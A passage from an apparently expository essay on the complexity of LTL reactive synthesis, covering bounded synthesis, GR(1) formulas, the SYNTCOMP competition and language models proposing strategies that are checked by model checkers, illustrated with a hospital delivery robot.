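Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017), in *mochart10 fixes*, computed the smallest deterministic automata for formulas from that paper. For one family, the automata had 15, 106 and 3,057 states for n = 1, 2 and 3, and the computation ran out of memory at n = 4. They also had to correct the formulas. In one, an error made the condition that checks for a repeated word trivially true, so the formula did not require any repetition.

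These formulas are obligations, which combine safety formulas with formulas that a finite part of the trace is enough to satisfy. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) explains that obligations do not need the full parity condition and that their deterministic automata can be minimized in polynomial time. At least 262 of the 959 different LTL specifications in SYNTCOMP's collection are obligations. However, the repeated-word formulas show that even the smallest automaton for an obligation may be doubly exponentially large.

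### A short program can have a huge number of states

The trolley robot's 2^1024 states require only 1,024 bits of memory. A few lines of code can reserve one bit for each possible tag, set the bit when that trolley passes, and look it up when the nurse asks.

This weakens Vardi's defence of synthesis against the complaint that 2EXPTIME is impractical. He points out that the smallest strategy may itself be doubly exponential in size, so designing it by hand cannot do better in the worst case. That holds for a designer who has to list every state, but a programmer could write the trolley program in minutes, while an algorithm that lists its states would never finish.

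Even the best program still needs memory exponential in n. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so 2^(2^n) states require at least 2^n bits. With 40-bit tags, the robot would need about 137 gigabytes.

The trolley order proves that writing out a strategy state by state can take doubly exponential time. It doesn't prove that deciding whether an order is realizable is hard, because the trolley order is obviously realizable. The hardness of that decision follows from the Turing machine argument.

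In *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012) studied whether realizable orders always have reasonably small programs, even when they need many states. They measured a program's size by counting both its instructions and its memory. Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, a logic for branching futures. Their clearest result is that every realizable CTL formula has a program of polynomial size if and only if PSPACE = EXPTIME, which most researchers think is false.

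They proved a weaker result for LTL. If every realizable formula had a program of at most exponential size, then EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, would equal 2EXPTIME. Complexity theorists generally doubt that also, so some formulas probably require programs of more than exponential size. In the other direction, PSPACE = EXPTIME would imply that programs of exponential size always exist.

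Fearnley and colleagues also suggest that the CTL formulas people write in practice may well have small programs. Their reason is that finding formulas that provably require large programs would prove that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, which researchers have long failed to do. This inference seems weak, because a formula can require a large program even if no one can prove it. A small program may also be slow. The ones in their main result can take exponentially many steps to respond to each input, which would be of little use to a robot when a nurse is waiting.

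### Easier and harder questions

Small changes to a command, or to the agent's situation, can make the question easier or harder.

| Question | Difficulty | What is different about the command or the agent |
|---|---|---|
| LTL satisfiability | PSPACE-complete | The agent controls everything, or the environment cooperates |
| Strong satisfiability | EXPSPACE-complete | The agent knows all future events in advance |
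| LTL realizability | 2EXPTIME-complete | The agent learns of events only as they happen |
| LTLf synthesis | 2EXPTIME-complete | The task ends |
| Prompt-LTL realizability | 2EXPTIME-complete | The agent must respond within some fixed time |
| CTL* synthesis, with complete or incomplete information | 2EXPTIME-complete | The command says which options must stay open; some events may be hidden from the agent |
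| LTL games with delay | 3EXPTIME-complete | The agent may put off its choices to see further ahead |
| Synthesis from S1S | Decidable, but nonelementary | The command can refer to arbitrary sets of moments |
| Distributed synthesis | Undecidable in general | Several agents have separate information |
| Parameterized synthesis | Undecidable in general | One program has to work for any number of agents |

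Satisfiability is easier because the algorithm needs only the first translation. It then only has to find a path to an accepting state and a loop back to that state, which it can do without storing the whole automaton.

An instruction is strongly satisfiable if, for every possible future, an agent that knew that future in advance would have a suitable response. *Complexity of Checking Strong Satisfiability of Reactive System Specifications* (Shimakawa, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2014) gives the example of a door that must eventually open after someone presses "open" and must stay shut while someone presses "close". No response works if someone presses both buttons and then holds "close" for ever. The nurse's order F atB is not strongly satisfiable either, because ward B's door may never open.

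An agent can refuse any order that fails this test, because the order is unrealizable. Some unrealizable orders still pass, such as the earlier lamp order, lamp ↔ F callA, which an agent could obey if it knew the future. The test may also be no easier than deciding realizability, since nobody has proved that EXPSPACE is smaller than 2EXPTIME. Shimakawa and colleagues describe it as easier or equally hard.

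Even if the task has an end, as in "deliver the linen and then switch off", the worst case is just as hard. Vardi notes that translating an LTLf formula into a deterministic automaton can still cause a doubly exponential blow-up. The game that follows is easier to solve, because an algorithm can do it in time proportional to the automaton's size.

Requiring promptness also leaves the complexity class unchanged. For instance, the hospital might ask the robot to answer ward A within some fixed number of steps without saying how many. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) covers such commands. The smallest number of steps the agent can guarantee may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a hospital that cares about response times should specify a limit.

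Some commands concern what the agent could do. A robot told to "always keep it possible to return to the charger" can obey without ever returning, as long as it always could. LTL cannot express this command, but the branching-time logic CTL* can. According to Finkbeiner, synthesis remains 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, and for both logics it stays in that class when some of the environment's propositions are hidden from the agent.

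An agent that can delay its choices may obey more orders, but deciding which ones is harder. The order lamp ↔ X callA, "light the lamp now if and only if ward A calls at the next step", becomes realizable if the robot can see the next step before it sets the lamp for this one. *Prompt Delay* (2016) proves that deciding whether some amount of delay is enough is 3EXPTIME-complete, one exponential above ordinary realizability. The proof again uses alternating machines, but with a tape of doubly exponential length.

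The agent may also not control when it gets to act, for example because it shares a lift or a processor. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Fair Realizability and Synthesis* studies programs that can rely only on fair scheduling, such as a guarantee that any program that stays ready will keep getting turns. If the specification is a Büchi automaton, deciding ordinary realizability takes exponential time, but deciding realizability under fair scheduling is 2EXPTIME-complete.

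With several agents, there may be no algorithm for deciding whether they can obey an instruction. Suppose two robots have to coordinate their deliveries, but each hears calls only from its own ward. Finkbeiner reports that Pnueli and Rosner proved distributed synthesis undecidable even for two independent processes. The problem is undecidable because each process receives information that the other cannot fully deduce. If the robots immediately shared every observation, a central program could control both, and the problem would be ordinary realizability. If they form a chain in which each robot knows everything that the next one knows, the problem is decidable, but the known method takes nonelementary time in the number of robots.

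Even though the problem is undecidable, Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler point out that an algorithm can eventually find a solution, if one exists, by listing all candidate programs and model-checking each in turn. The search can be long, because a process with k states has about 2^(k²) possible transition relations. If no solution exists, the search never ends, and while it runs the robots cannot tell whether they should refuse the order or keep waiting.

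A hospital that keeps buying robots would want one program that works for a fleet of any size. Finding such a program is called parameterized synthesis. Some of these problems have a cutoff, which is a fleet size where any program that works at that size also works at every larger one. The designer then only has to solve the problem for a fixed number of robots, though that is still a distributed synthesis problem. In a 2018 thesis on parameterized systems, Khalimov proved new cutoffs for several kinds of system and used one to synthesize a controller for an industrial communication bus.

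## Does the worst case matter in practice?

A 2EXPTIME bound describes the hardest formulas of each length, and a hospital robot may never receive one of those. Vardi defends synthesis on this ground, calling worst-case analysis "pessimistic" and pointing to software that works well on other hard problems. SAT solvers, which look for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true, handle huge formulas although the problem is NP-complete. Model checkers are useful although their problem is PSPACE-complete. Mona, a tool that translates logical formulas about finite sequences into automata, is useful although its worst case is nonelementary.

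The comparison shows that a worst-case bound doesn't predict how a tool will perform on the problems people give it, but it doesn't show that synthesis tools perform well. A SAT solver's answer is never longer than the formula, whereas a synthesis tool may have to build an enormous automaton before it has any answer. Vardi cites a 2005 study by Althoff, Thomas and Wallmeier in which an automaton with only nine states grew to one with over a million. A specification of realistic size can produce a nondeterministic automaton with hundreds of states.

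Vardi does not present synthesis as a solved problem. According to its abstract, the 2018 talk that contains this defence covered "both successes and failures". In *Synthesis United* (2022), Vardi said that LTL had been less successful in synthesis than in model checking because the algorithms for infinite traces are so difficult. On this view, the field needs algorithms that "blow up only on hard instances".

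Current tools partly achieve this by not building the whole game. One of the best, ltlsynt, looks for parts of a specification that concern different outputs and solves each part separately, as Duret-Lutz and colleagues explain. Suppose a robot has one rule for its lamp and another for its movements, and each rule needs a game with 1,000 states. The tool solves these two games instead of a single game that could have a million states. Its main rival, SemML, builds the game piece by piece and uses machine learning to choose which piece to explore next. It can stop once the explored part is enough to determine the winner.

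People also tend to write fairly simple formulas. Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that 40 of 55 standard specification patterns are obligations, as are 16 of 25 formulas that other researchers gathered from the literature. Obligations can have huge automata, as the repeated-word formulas did, but once a tool has the automaton, it can solve the game in time proportional to the automaton's size.

### The annual competition

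Researchers founded SYNTCOMP, a competition for synthesis tools, in 2014, partly to make the tools good enough for industry. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 synthesis track had 1,586 specifications, with 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and SemML solved 1,295, about 82% each. The ranking means little, since Duret-Lutz and colleagues attribute it to "a technical defect in SemML", the 2024 winner.

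These tools therefore solve most of the specifications they get, but whether they would do as well on orders given to a robot depends on what is in the collection. The organizers keep specifications that challenge the best tools, so everyday orders may be easier. On the other hand, many of the specifications describe the same system at different sizes. One is for a detector that signals only when all its clients have reported since the last signal, and the collection includes it for ten different numbers of clients, up to 27. Schmitt and colleagues identified 57 such families. ltlsynt and SemML each solved the largest member of only 19 families.

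So the overall score of 82% depends partly on how many small versions the organizers include. For a hospital, size would mean the number of wards, doors and standing tasks. A tool that handles every order today might start to fail when the hospital opens a new wing.

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran ltlsynt on the 433 competition specifications labelled realizable, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 396, taking 4.6 seconds on average and about five minutes at most. The average implies that at least 366 of these took less than a minute. Of the other 37 specifications, ltlsynt ran out of time on 34 and crashed on 3. So most of these specifications were either solved quickly or not solved within ten minutes.

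This sample may be easier than the full collection. Schmitt and colleagues counted 709 of the 1,586 specifications that are not labelled as realizable or unrealizable, and these are probably harder on average.

### Language models as solvers

A language model can propose a strategy without building an automaton or a game. Schmitt and colleagues tested this on all 1,586 specifications with two reasoning models, language models that generate intermediate reasoning before answering. They first removed names and comments because these might give hints.

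For each specification, the model had to write a program in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The program had to satisfy the specification if it was realizable, and otherwise had to act as the environment and make every possible system violate it. A model checker then tested the program. When it found a counterexample, a trace on which the program failed, the researchers gave the trace to the model and asked it to repair the program.

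OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt, 1,449 after one repair and 1,467 after two, or 92% of the total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193, 1,311 and 1,355 at the same stages. GPT-5.5 beat ltlsynt without feedback, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it after one round of feedback.

The gap was widest on the largest member of each family, where GPT-5.5 solved 41 of 57 on average and the conventional tools solved 19. One likely reason is that the models write short programs and do not have to work through the states. The program for the 27-client detector, a real counterpart of the trolley robot's program, uses a 27-bit register to record which clients have reported. The register can hold about 134 million different values, but the program has fewer than twenty lines.

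The models' success depends heavily on the reasoning they generate before answering. Schmitt and colleagues measured the length of this reasoning in tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

| GPT-5.5's reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Solved at the first attempt, out of 1,586 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
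| High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 8% of the specifications, which is discouraging for an agent that has to reply at once. With medium reasoning, it roughly matched ltlsynt. Further reasoning helped less. Moving from the high to the highest setting used 29% more tokens and solved 14 more specifications, whereas the first round of counterexamples added 57.

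Two months earlier, Egolf and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion. In their experiment, GPT-5 solved 229 specifications and ltlsynt solved 396. They tried only the 433 specifications labelled realizable, so GPT-5's success rate was 53%, not the 14% implied by Schmitt and colleagues, who list its result as 229 out of 1,586. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Egolf and colleagues | Schmitt and colleagues |
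|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 (also Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Specifications | 433, all labelled realizable | 1,586, realizable and unrealizable |
| Form of the answer | A state machine in the model checker's input language, or a circuit of logic gates | A Verilog program |
| Reasoning | Medium, with at most 16,384 output tokens | Highest setting |
| Attempts | One | Up to three, with counterexamples |
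| Time limit | 10 minutes for the answer and the check together | 10 minutes for the check |
| Solved | 229 (53%) as state machines, 150 (35%) as circuits | 1,392 (88%) at first, 1,467 (92%) after two repairs |

Schmitt and colleagues name four of these differences as key: including unrealizable specifications, asking for Verilog, giving counterexamples and allowing more reasoning. The published figures suggest that the last two explain only a small part of the gap. Counterexamples account for 75 of GPT-5.5's 1,467 solutions. GPT-5.5 on its medium setting solved 81% of its specifications with an average of 3,450 reasoning tokens, while GPT-5 solved 53% with an average of 8,930 output tokens. GPT-5 hit its token limit on 72 specifications, but solving all of them would have raised its success rate only to 70%.

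The remaining possible explanations are the newer model, the Verilog format and the different mix of specifications. All three changed together, so comparing the two studies cannot separate their effects. The format certainly matters. When Egolf and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a circuit of logic gates, 145 of its answers contained syntax errors, compared with 51 when they asked for a state machine. Of its 204 failures with state machines, only 40 were valid machines that violated the specification. In the rest, the answer contained syntax errors, GPT-5 ran out of tokens, or the model checker ran out of time.

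OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so current models could probably solve more than 1,467.

### Checking the guesses

The loop can be sound even though a language model often gives wrong answers, because it accepts only answers that the model checker has proved correct. A program that satisfies the formula on all its traces is correct however it was found. Similarly, a program that plays the environment and defeats every possible system proves that the specification is unrealizable. Büchi and Landweber's theorem implies that one side always has a winning strategy with finite memory, so there is always a correct program to find, either for the system or for the environment.

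A machine that gets stuck has no infinite traces, so it trivially satisfies every LTL formula. Egolf and colleagues therefore set the model checker to reject machines that could get stuck. They also tested whether the successful machines were deterministic, since a machine that leaves its next move open isn't a strategy.

Guess-and-check does not guarantee an eventual answer. If three guesses fail, the order may still be realizable, and the agent has learned almost nothing about whether it is. The classical algorithm would settle the question given enough time and memory.

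Checking a program against its specification is often the bottleneck. Schmitt and colleagues stopped checking after 600 seconds, and they report that this left a significant fraction of the specifications unresolved. Some of the programs whose checks timed out may have been correct. The limit would have affected more specifications if the researchers had not divided up the work. When a specification lists several guarantees under the same assumptions, the model checker can test the program against one guarantee at a time.

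In Egolf and colleagues' experiment, the model checker ran out of time on 41 of GPT-5's state machines, and did so again on all 41 when given a fresh ten minutes for each. It also failed to finish within ten minutes on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 solutions, though ltlsynt had found each of them in about five minutes or less. Checking those 42 strategies took longer than finding them, even though model checking is in a lower complexity class. This is possible because the strategy is part of the model checker's input, and a synthesized strategy can be very large.

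Skipping the check is risky even for ltlsynt, whose algorithm produces only correct strategies, because the software can have bugs. In September 2026 the developers of Spot, the library that includes ltlsynt, fixed a bug that, under a particular setting, could make ltlsynt declare unrealizable specifications realizable. They fixed another that gave wrong results in rare cases. A robot that relied on such a result could accept an order it cannot guarantee to carry out.

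An agent in a hurry could also ask the language model to check its own strategy, but *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. It tested how well language models could reason about machines synthesized from competition specifications. DeepSeek R1 got 96% of the steps right when simulating a machine on a given series of inputs, but scored 32% when identifying which inputs had been necessary for an output. Checking a strategy is like the second task in that both require the model to consider inputs that did not occur.

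### Answering a live command

An hour per specification is a good result for a chip designer, because the designer solves the problem once, the factory may make millions of copies, and nobody can repair a faulty circuit after production. A nurse who has just given a robot an order needs an answer within seconds.

Guess-and-check is also too slow for this on hard specifications. Schmitt and colleagues report that one call to GPT-5.5 on a challenging specification takes about four minutes at the highest setting. One attempt and two repairs, with each check running close to its limit, would take about 42 minutes. In Egolf and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 took 107 seconds on average even when it succeeded.

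The average of 4.6 seconds for ltlsynt is more encouraging, but that is the time for one realizability problem. At that rate, an agent testing whether it can keep each of twenty standing tasks alongside the new order would need about a minute and a half, or hours if a few of the tests ran for as long as the competition allows. The agent can also infer little from waiting. If ltlsynt has not answered after a minute, it may finish within the next four minutes or still be running after ten.

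If a specification takes too long to process, chip designers can simplify it or leave the computer running over the weekend. The robot can't do either, because it has to respond to the order as the nurse gave it.

Vardi's defence also relies on hard instances being rare, and they may not stay rare if someone tries to stall the robot by looking for orders that its solver handles badly and giving it those. Better solvers would make such orders harder to find but could not eliminate them, because the 2EXPTIME lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that uses a language model.

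## What does a search for small strategies show?

The classical algorithm builds a game big enough for the largest strategy an order could require, even if a strategy with two memory states would do. Bounded synthesis looks for small strategies first. In *Bounded Synthesis*, Schewe and Finkbeiner (2007) limit the number of states, search up to that limit, and raise it if the search fails. They doubt that huge strategies are worth considering, since these would probably not fit into the available memory.

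### An automaton that follows every run

Suppose that the robot now has to answer calls from both wards, that the door of ward B is permanently open, and that the robot is at one ward or the other at every step. Its order is

G(callA → F atA) ∧ G(callB → F atB).

The method first negates the order and translates the negation into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Here the negation means that a ward calls and the robot never visits it from then on. Three states are enough. The automaton starts in "watching" and can stay there for ever. If ward A calls while the robot is at B, the automaton can also move to "A waiting" and stay there until the robot visits A, which ends that run. "B waiting" works the same way. The automaton accepts a trace if some run stays in a waiting state for ever, which means a call went unanswered.

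The next step keeps the same states and transitions but changes the acceptance condition. A universal co-Büchi automaton accepts a trace if every run visits the marked states, now called rejecting states, only finitely often. When the two waiting states are the rejecting states, the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the original order.

This makes determinization unnecessary. A nondeterministic automaton causes trouble in a game because one player has to choose a run without knowing the future. A universal automaton follows all runs at once, so neither player has to choose one. The translation involves one exponential increase in size. According to Di Giampaolo, Geeraerts and colleagues (2011), in *Safraless Procedures for Timed Specifications*, programs that used Safra's method had handled automata with about 8 to 12 states, while methods that avoided it could handle automata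 with hundreds.

### A numbering that proves a strategy correct

The simplest correct strategy for the two wards alternates between them and needs two states. To prove it correct, we pair each strategy state with each automaton state and give every reachable pair a whole number. The number must never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters or stays in a rejecting state.

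| | Watching | A waiting | B waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to A next | 0 | 1 | unreachable |
| Robot goes to B next | 0 | unreachable | 1 |

If ward B calls while the robot is at A, the automaton can move from the 0 in the top row to the 1 in the bottom row. The robot then goes to B, and that run ends. All the other steps also satisfy the rule, so no call can wait forever.

Now suppose the robot parks at ward A. After a call from B, the pair "stay at A, B waiting" leads back to itself, so its number would have to be greater than itself, and no valid numbering exists. Schewe and Finkbeiner proved that a strategy with n states satisfies the order if and only if a valid numbering exists, and that the numbers never need to exceed n times the number of rejecting states.

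### Giving the search to a solver

So far somebody had to propose the strategy, but in bounded synthesis a solver finds the strategy and the numbering together. The constraints require that the starting pair has a number and that every step obeys the rule. The unknowns are the robot's actions, its changes of state and the numbers. Schewe and Finkbeiner wrote the constraints for an SMT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that can also handle integers. Once the number of states, n, is fixed, a SAT solver can also solve the constraints. If the solver finds a solution, the values give the robot's strategy. If there is no solution, no strategy with n states exists, and the search continues with a larger n.

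In *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis*, Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2018) explain that the number of variables limits this approach. The plain SAT version has a separate variable for each combination of current state, input and next state. With ten strategy states and ten propositions that the environment controls, that makes 102,400 variables for the transitions alone. They also tried quantified Boolean formulas, which can express "for every input" directly, without listing the inputs.

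In experiments that allowed an hour and 8 GB of memory per specification, the quantified version did better overall, but the results varied a lot with the type of specification. One family described arbiters, circuits that share a resource among several clients. The quantified version solved the simple arbiters for up to eight clients in a total of 2.7 seconds, while the SAT version took about 17 minutes to get to seven. Acacia, a tool that solves games instead, also reached eight clients, in 59 seconds. But on a family of buffers, Acacia reached size six and both bounded versions stopped at two. The quantified version still lists the strategy's states one by one, which probably explains part of this gap.

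If n, the limit on the number of states, rises by one each round, the first strategy found is also the smallest. *BoSy* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2018) describes a tool that relies on this guarantee and won the LTL synthesis track of SYNTCOMP in 2016. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) lists a second version of BoSy that raised the limit exponentially, which takes fewer rounds but can return a strategy with more states than necessary.

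### Capping the visits to rejecting states

Filiot and colleagues use the same universal automaton but instead put a cap, K, on how many times any run may visit rejecting states. In the two-ward example, each visit is a step at which a call is still waiting, so the cap works like a deadline. With K = 0, the robot would have to answer every call immediately, which is impossible if both wards call together. With K = 1, it can alternate between the wards.

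The cap turns the order into a safety condition, because any violation now shows up after finitely many steps. It also rules out some correct behaviour. A robot that took one step to answer the first call, two for the second and so on would satisfy the order but exceed every cap. But a robot with finitely many memory states cannot keep lengthening its delays like this. Since finite memory is enough for every realizable LTL formula, each such formula has a cap that is high enough.

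The resulting game has one counter for each automaton state. Each counter records the highest number of rejecting visits on any run now in that state, or −1 if there is no such run. The robot loses if any counter exceeds K. The game can have a great many positions. With 20 automaton states and K = 2, the counters have 4²⁰ safe combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

Filiot and colleagues avoid storing them all by using the order among positions. If the robot can win with the counters at 1 and 2, it can also win with them at 0 and 2 or at 1 and 1, because lower counters leave more room below the cap. So the algorithm only has to keep the highest winning positions. These form an antichain, which means that no position in the set is at least as high as another in every counter. In a small example, where the instruction is "grant every request at some later step", one position represents the robot's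 whole winning region, and the strategy is to grant all the time.

The saving is not guaranteed. To work backwards through the game, the algorithm must find positions from which every move by the environment stays in the winning region. Filiot and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this with antichains unless P = NP.

### Yes, no and unknown

Neither search is a good way to discover that an order is unrealizable. If no strategy exists, the solver fails at every n, and the robot can conclude that none exists only when n reaches a limit beyond which larger strategies cannot help. For a universal automaton with m states, Filiot and colleagues put this limit at m^(2m+2) + 1 strategy states, which is 6,562 for m = 3 and about 10²² for m = 10. Since m can be exponential in the length of the order, the limit can be doubly exponential in that length.

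The remedy is to run a second search at the same time, for a strategy the environment can use to make the order fail. Büchi and Landweber's theorem implies that one side always has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy. For the nurse's original order, F atB, with a door that may jam, the environment's winning strategy has one state, "keep the door shut", so the second search finds it immediately. The robot can also tell the nurse about this strategy when it refuses the order.

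With limits on both searches, the robot can get three answers.

| Search for the robot's strategy | Search for the environment's strategy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Stopped | Yes |
| Stopped | Succeeds | No |
| Finds nothing within its limit | Finds nothing within its limit | Unknown |

In practice the searches often end early. In all of Filiot and colleagues' experiments, one of the two searches succeeded with a cap below 3, although the cap required in theory is 39,372 even for an automaton with three states.

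But for some orders, the searches return "unknown" at any limit the robot could reach. The earlier trolley order, with ten-bit tags, needs a strategy with 2^1024 states, so the first search cannot succeed. The second cannot succeed either, because the order is realizable. If the robot treated "unknown" as "no", it would refuse an order that it could obey with a few lines of code.

Only a doubly exponential limit removes the third answer, and for several robots with separate information there may be no such limit. Schewe and Finkbeiner's constraints also cover several robots, with the added condition that a robot must act the same way after any two histories it cannot tell apart. The solver will always give an answer for fixed limits, although the problem without limits is undecidable.

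### What the limits cost

Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues (2011) show in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments* that whether a limit on size makes synthesis easier depends on what one compares. They assumed that the specification was already a deterministic Büchi automaton, so that they could separate the limits' effect on computational complexity from the complexity of translating the formula.

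| Whose number of states is limited | Difficulty of deciding whether the agent can succeed |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Quadratic time |
| The agent's | NP-complete |
| The agent's and the environment's | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| The environment's | At least NP-hard and at most 2EXPTIME |

Without a limit on memory, the agent can use the automaton itself as its memory, and the algorithm only has to solve a simple game. With a limit of n states, the algorithm must determine whether a smaller memory is enough. Kupferman and colleagues prove that this is hard using a problem about graphs. In a hospital version of the problem, each call names a corridor, and at the next step the robot has to be at one of the corridor's two ends. If every strategy state fixes one position, a robot with n states can stand in at most n places. It can obey the order exactly when some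 n places include an end of every corridor. Deciding whether n such places exist is the NP-complete problem Vertex Cover.

Kupferman and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect to do better than brute-force search. This goes further than their proof, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, but not one much faster than trying every strategy. SAT solvers are much faster than brute force on many NP-complete problems, which is why Schewe and Finkbeiner's method is useful.

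The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of the form "is there a short X such that every short Y passes a quick test?" Here X is an agent with n states and Y is an environment with k states. Such questions are probably harder than those in NP, because after guessing an agent, an algorithm still has to check that no environment defeats it.

Limiting the environment is reasonable because the usual theory allows a hospital door's behavior to depend on everything the robot has ever done, in whatever way would thwart the robot, and real doors don't behave like that. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) applies bounded synthesis with a related limit on the length of the pattern in which the environment's inputs eventually repeat.

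Limiting the environment to k states can make an unrealizable order realizable, but it makes the computation harder. The robot can use its early moves to learn which environment it faces, and the algorithm has to keep track of everything the robot could learn. A deterministic automaton that recognizes which behaviour a k-state environment could have produced needs at least 2^(2^k) states, or about 4.3 billion for k = 5. Kupferman and colleagues' algorithm takes time doubly exponential in k, and they left open whether a faster one exists.

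### When neither side can win

Limiting the environment can also destroy determinacy. Kupferman and colleagues illustrate this with

G(q ↔ X p),

where the agent controls q and the environment controls p. Let q be the robot's lamp and p a call from ward A. The robot must then light its lamp at a step exactly when ward A will call at the next one. In their setting the agent moves first at each step.

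An environment with one state has no memory, so it has to do the same thing at every step. Ward A either always calls or never calls. If the robot knew which, it could leave its lamp on in the first case and off in the second. But it has to set the lamp at the first step, before seeing anything, and either setting fails against one of the two environments. So no strategy for the robot works against both. No one-state environment defeats every robot either, since each loses to a robot with the right lamp setting.

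The result depends on the order of moves. If the robot could see whether ward A was calling before it first set the lamp, it would know what would happen at every later step and would win.

The environment can win the original game with a two-state strategy. Ward A calls at every step until the robot lights its lamp, and never calls from then on. If the robot ever lights the lamp, it loses because no call follows. If it never does, it loses because ward A calls at the second step although the lamp was off at the first. A search for the environment's strategy therefore finds nothing at a limit of one state and succeeds at two.

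The paper's general theorem shows that raising the limit does not always help. For every k, there is a formula for which no agent of any size can guarantee success against all k-state environments, while no k-state environment can defeat every agent. The proof uses two particular environments, E₁ and E₂, and lets the agent choose between two tests. The first test is a series of actions to which every other k-state environment responds differently from E₁, and the agent wins if the responses it gets differ from E₁'s. The second test does the same with E₂. An agent that knows its opponent can always choose a test that works, but one that doesn't know may choose the first test against E₁ or the second against E₂, and lose.

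When a robot assumes a simple environment, a search may fail because neither the robot nor the hospital has a winning strategy, whereas "unknown" usually means that one exists and the search stopped too soon. The robot may then have to refuse an order without being able to identify any one way the hospital could always defeat it.

Kupferman and colleagues found an exception for orders that the robot can still fulfil whatever it does at first, such as GF atB, "keep returning to ward B". The robot can experiment until it has identified the environment and then follow the right strategy, so if every k-state environment has some agent that succeeds against it, a single agent succeeds against all of them. The exception does not cover the robot's usual duties, because one step into the operating theatre during the experiments would permanently violate its safety requirement, and a call from ward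 A might go unanswered.

### Are small strategies the ones we want?

A two-state strategy is easy to run and to explain. A nurse can understand "the robot alternates between the wards" and object if it is wrong, which nobody could do with a table of a million states. Finkbeiner and Schewe say in the later journal version of their work that the simplest solutions are often the most useful. Game-based tools can miss these solutions. Faymonville and colleagues found that their quantified encoding produced much smaller circuits than Acacia, whose strategies may depend on the state of the specification automaton as well as on what the robot needs to remember. A strategy's simplicity depends on more than its number of states, and *Bounded Cycle Synthesis* (2016) also limits the number of cycles a strategy can go through.

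It is less clear how often small strategies are enough. Schewe and Finkbeiner say the smallest one is typically far below the theoretical limit. Filiot and colleagues' low caps on rejecting visits seem to support this, but a low cap does not guarantee a small strategy. The trolley order needs no rejecting visits, because the robot only has to avoid giving a wrong answer, but its smallest strategy is enormous.

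A short program can run a strategy with many states, while a solver that lists states individually may have difficulty handling a few dozen. If the search finds nothing up to n = 20, then no strategy with 20 or fewer states exists, but the command may still be simple enough for the robot's hardware. The commands most likely to be misjudged as too complicated are those that require the robot to remember many independent facts, such as which of thirty patients have had their medicine.

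Preferring small strategies can also produce unwanted behaviour. If the robot's only task is to answer ward A, a search that starts at n = 1 will find the strategy of parking in ward A before any that returns to the corridor between calls. A hospital that wants the robot back in the corridor therefore has to include that in the order.

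## Which instructions can be checked quickly?

Bounded synthesis accepts any LTL formula but restricts the strategies it looks for. Another approach is to restrict the formulas. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published a fast synthesis method for formulas in a form called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the full account of the method.

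### The GR(1) form

A GR(1) formula is an implication with the same three parts on each side:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF J₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ ... ∧ GF Kₙ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains what the agent must guarantee. θ is a condition on the start, ρ is a rule for every step, and each J or K is a condition that must hold infinitely often. The only temporal operator allowed in these conditions is "next", which ρ may use to relate one step to the following one. The agent's rule can also refer to the environment's next move, because the environment moves first.

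The delivery robot's task from the first section already has this form, except for its standing task, G(callA → F atA), and the nurse's order, F atB. Each of these needs one extra variable. The first, "pending", is true while a call from ward A is unanswered. The second, "visited", becomes true when the robot first enters ward B and stays true from then on.

| | Environment | Robot |
|---|---|---|
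| Start | no condition | atB → doorOpen |
| Rule for every step | no condition | ¬inTheatre; (atB ↔ X atB) ∨ X doorOpen |
| Infinitely often | doorOpen | ¬pending; visited |

The robot also has rules that keep the two new variables up to date. For "pending" the rule is

X pending ↔ (X ¬atA ∧ (pending ∨ X callA)).

If a call were never answered, "pending" would stay true forever, so "¬pending infinitely often" means that the robot answers every call. "Visited" stays true once the robot has visited ward B, so "visited infinitely often" means that the robot visits ward B at least once.

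### Two ways to read the implication

Read as an ordinary implication, the formula has the flaw described earlier: because ¬inTheatre is on the right-hand side, the robot may drive through the theatre if the door jams. Bloem and colleagues therefore prefer a strict reading, which separates the three levels:

- if the environment's start is correct, the agent's start must be correct;
- the agent must obey its step rule for as long as the environment has obeyed its own;
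- if the environment also meets all its recurring conditions, the agent must meet its recurring goals.

The hospital's only assumption is a recurring one, so under the strict reading the robot must always stay out of the theatre.

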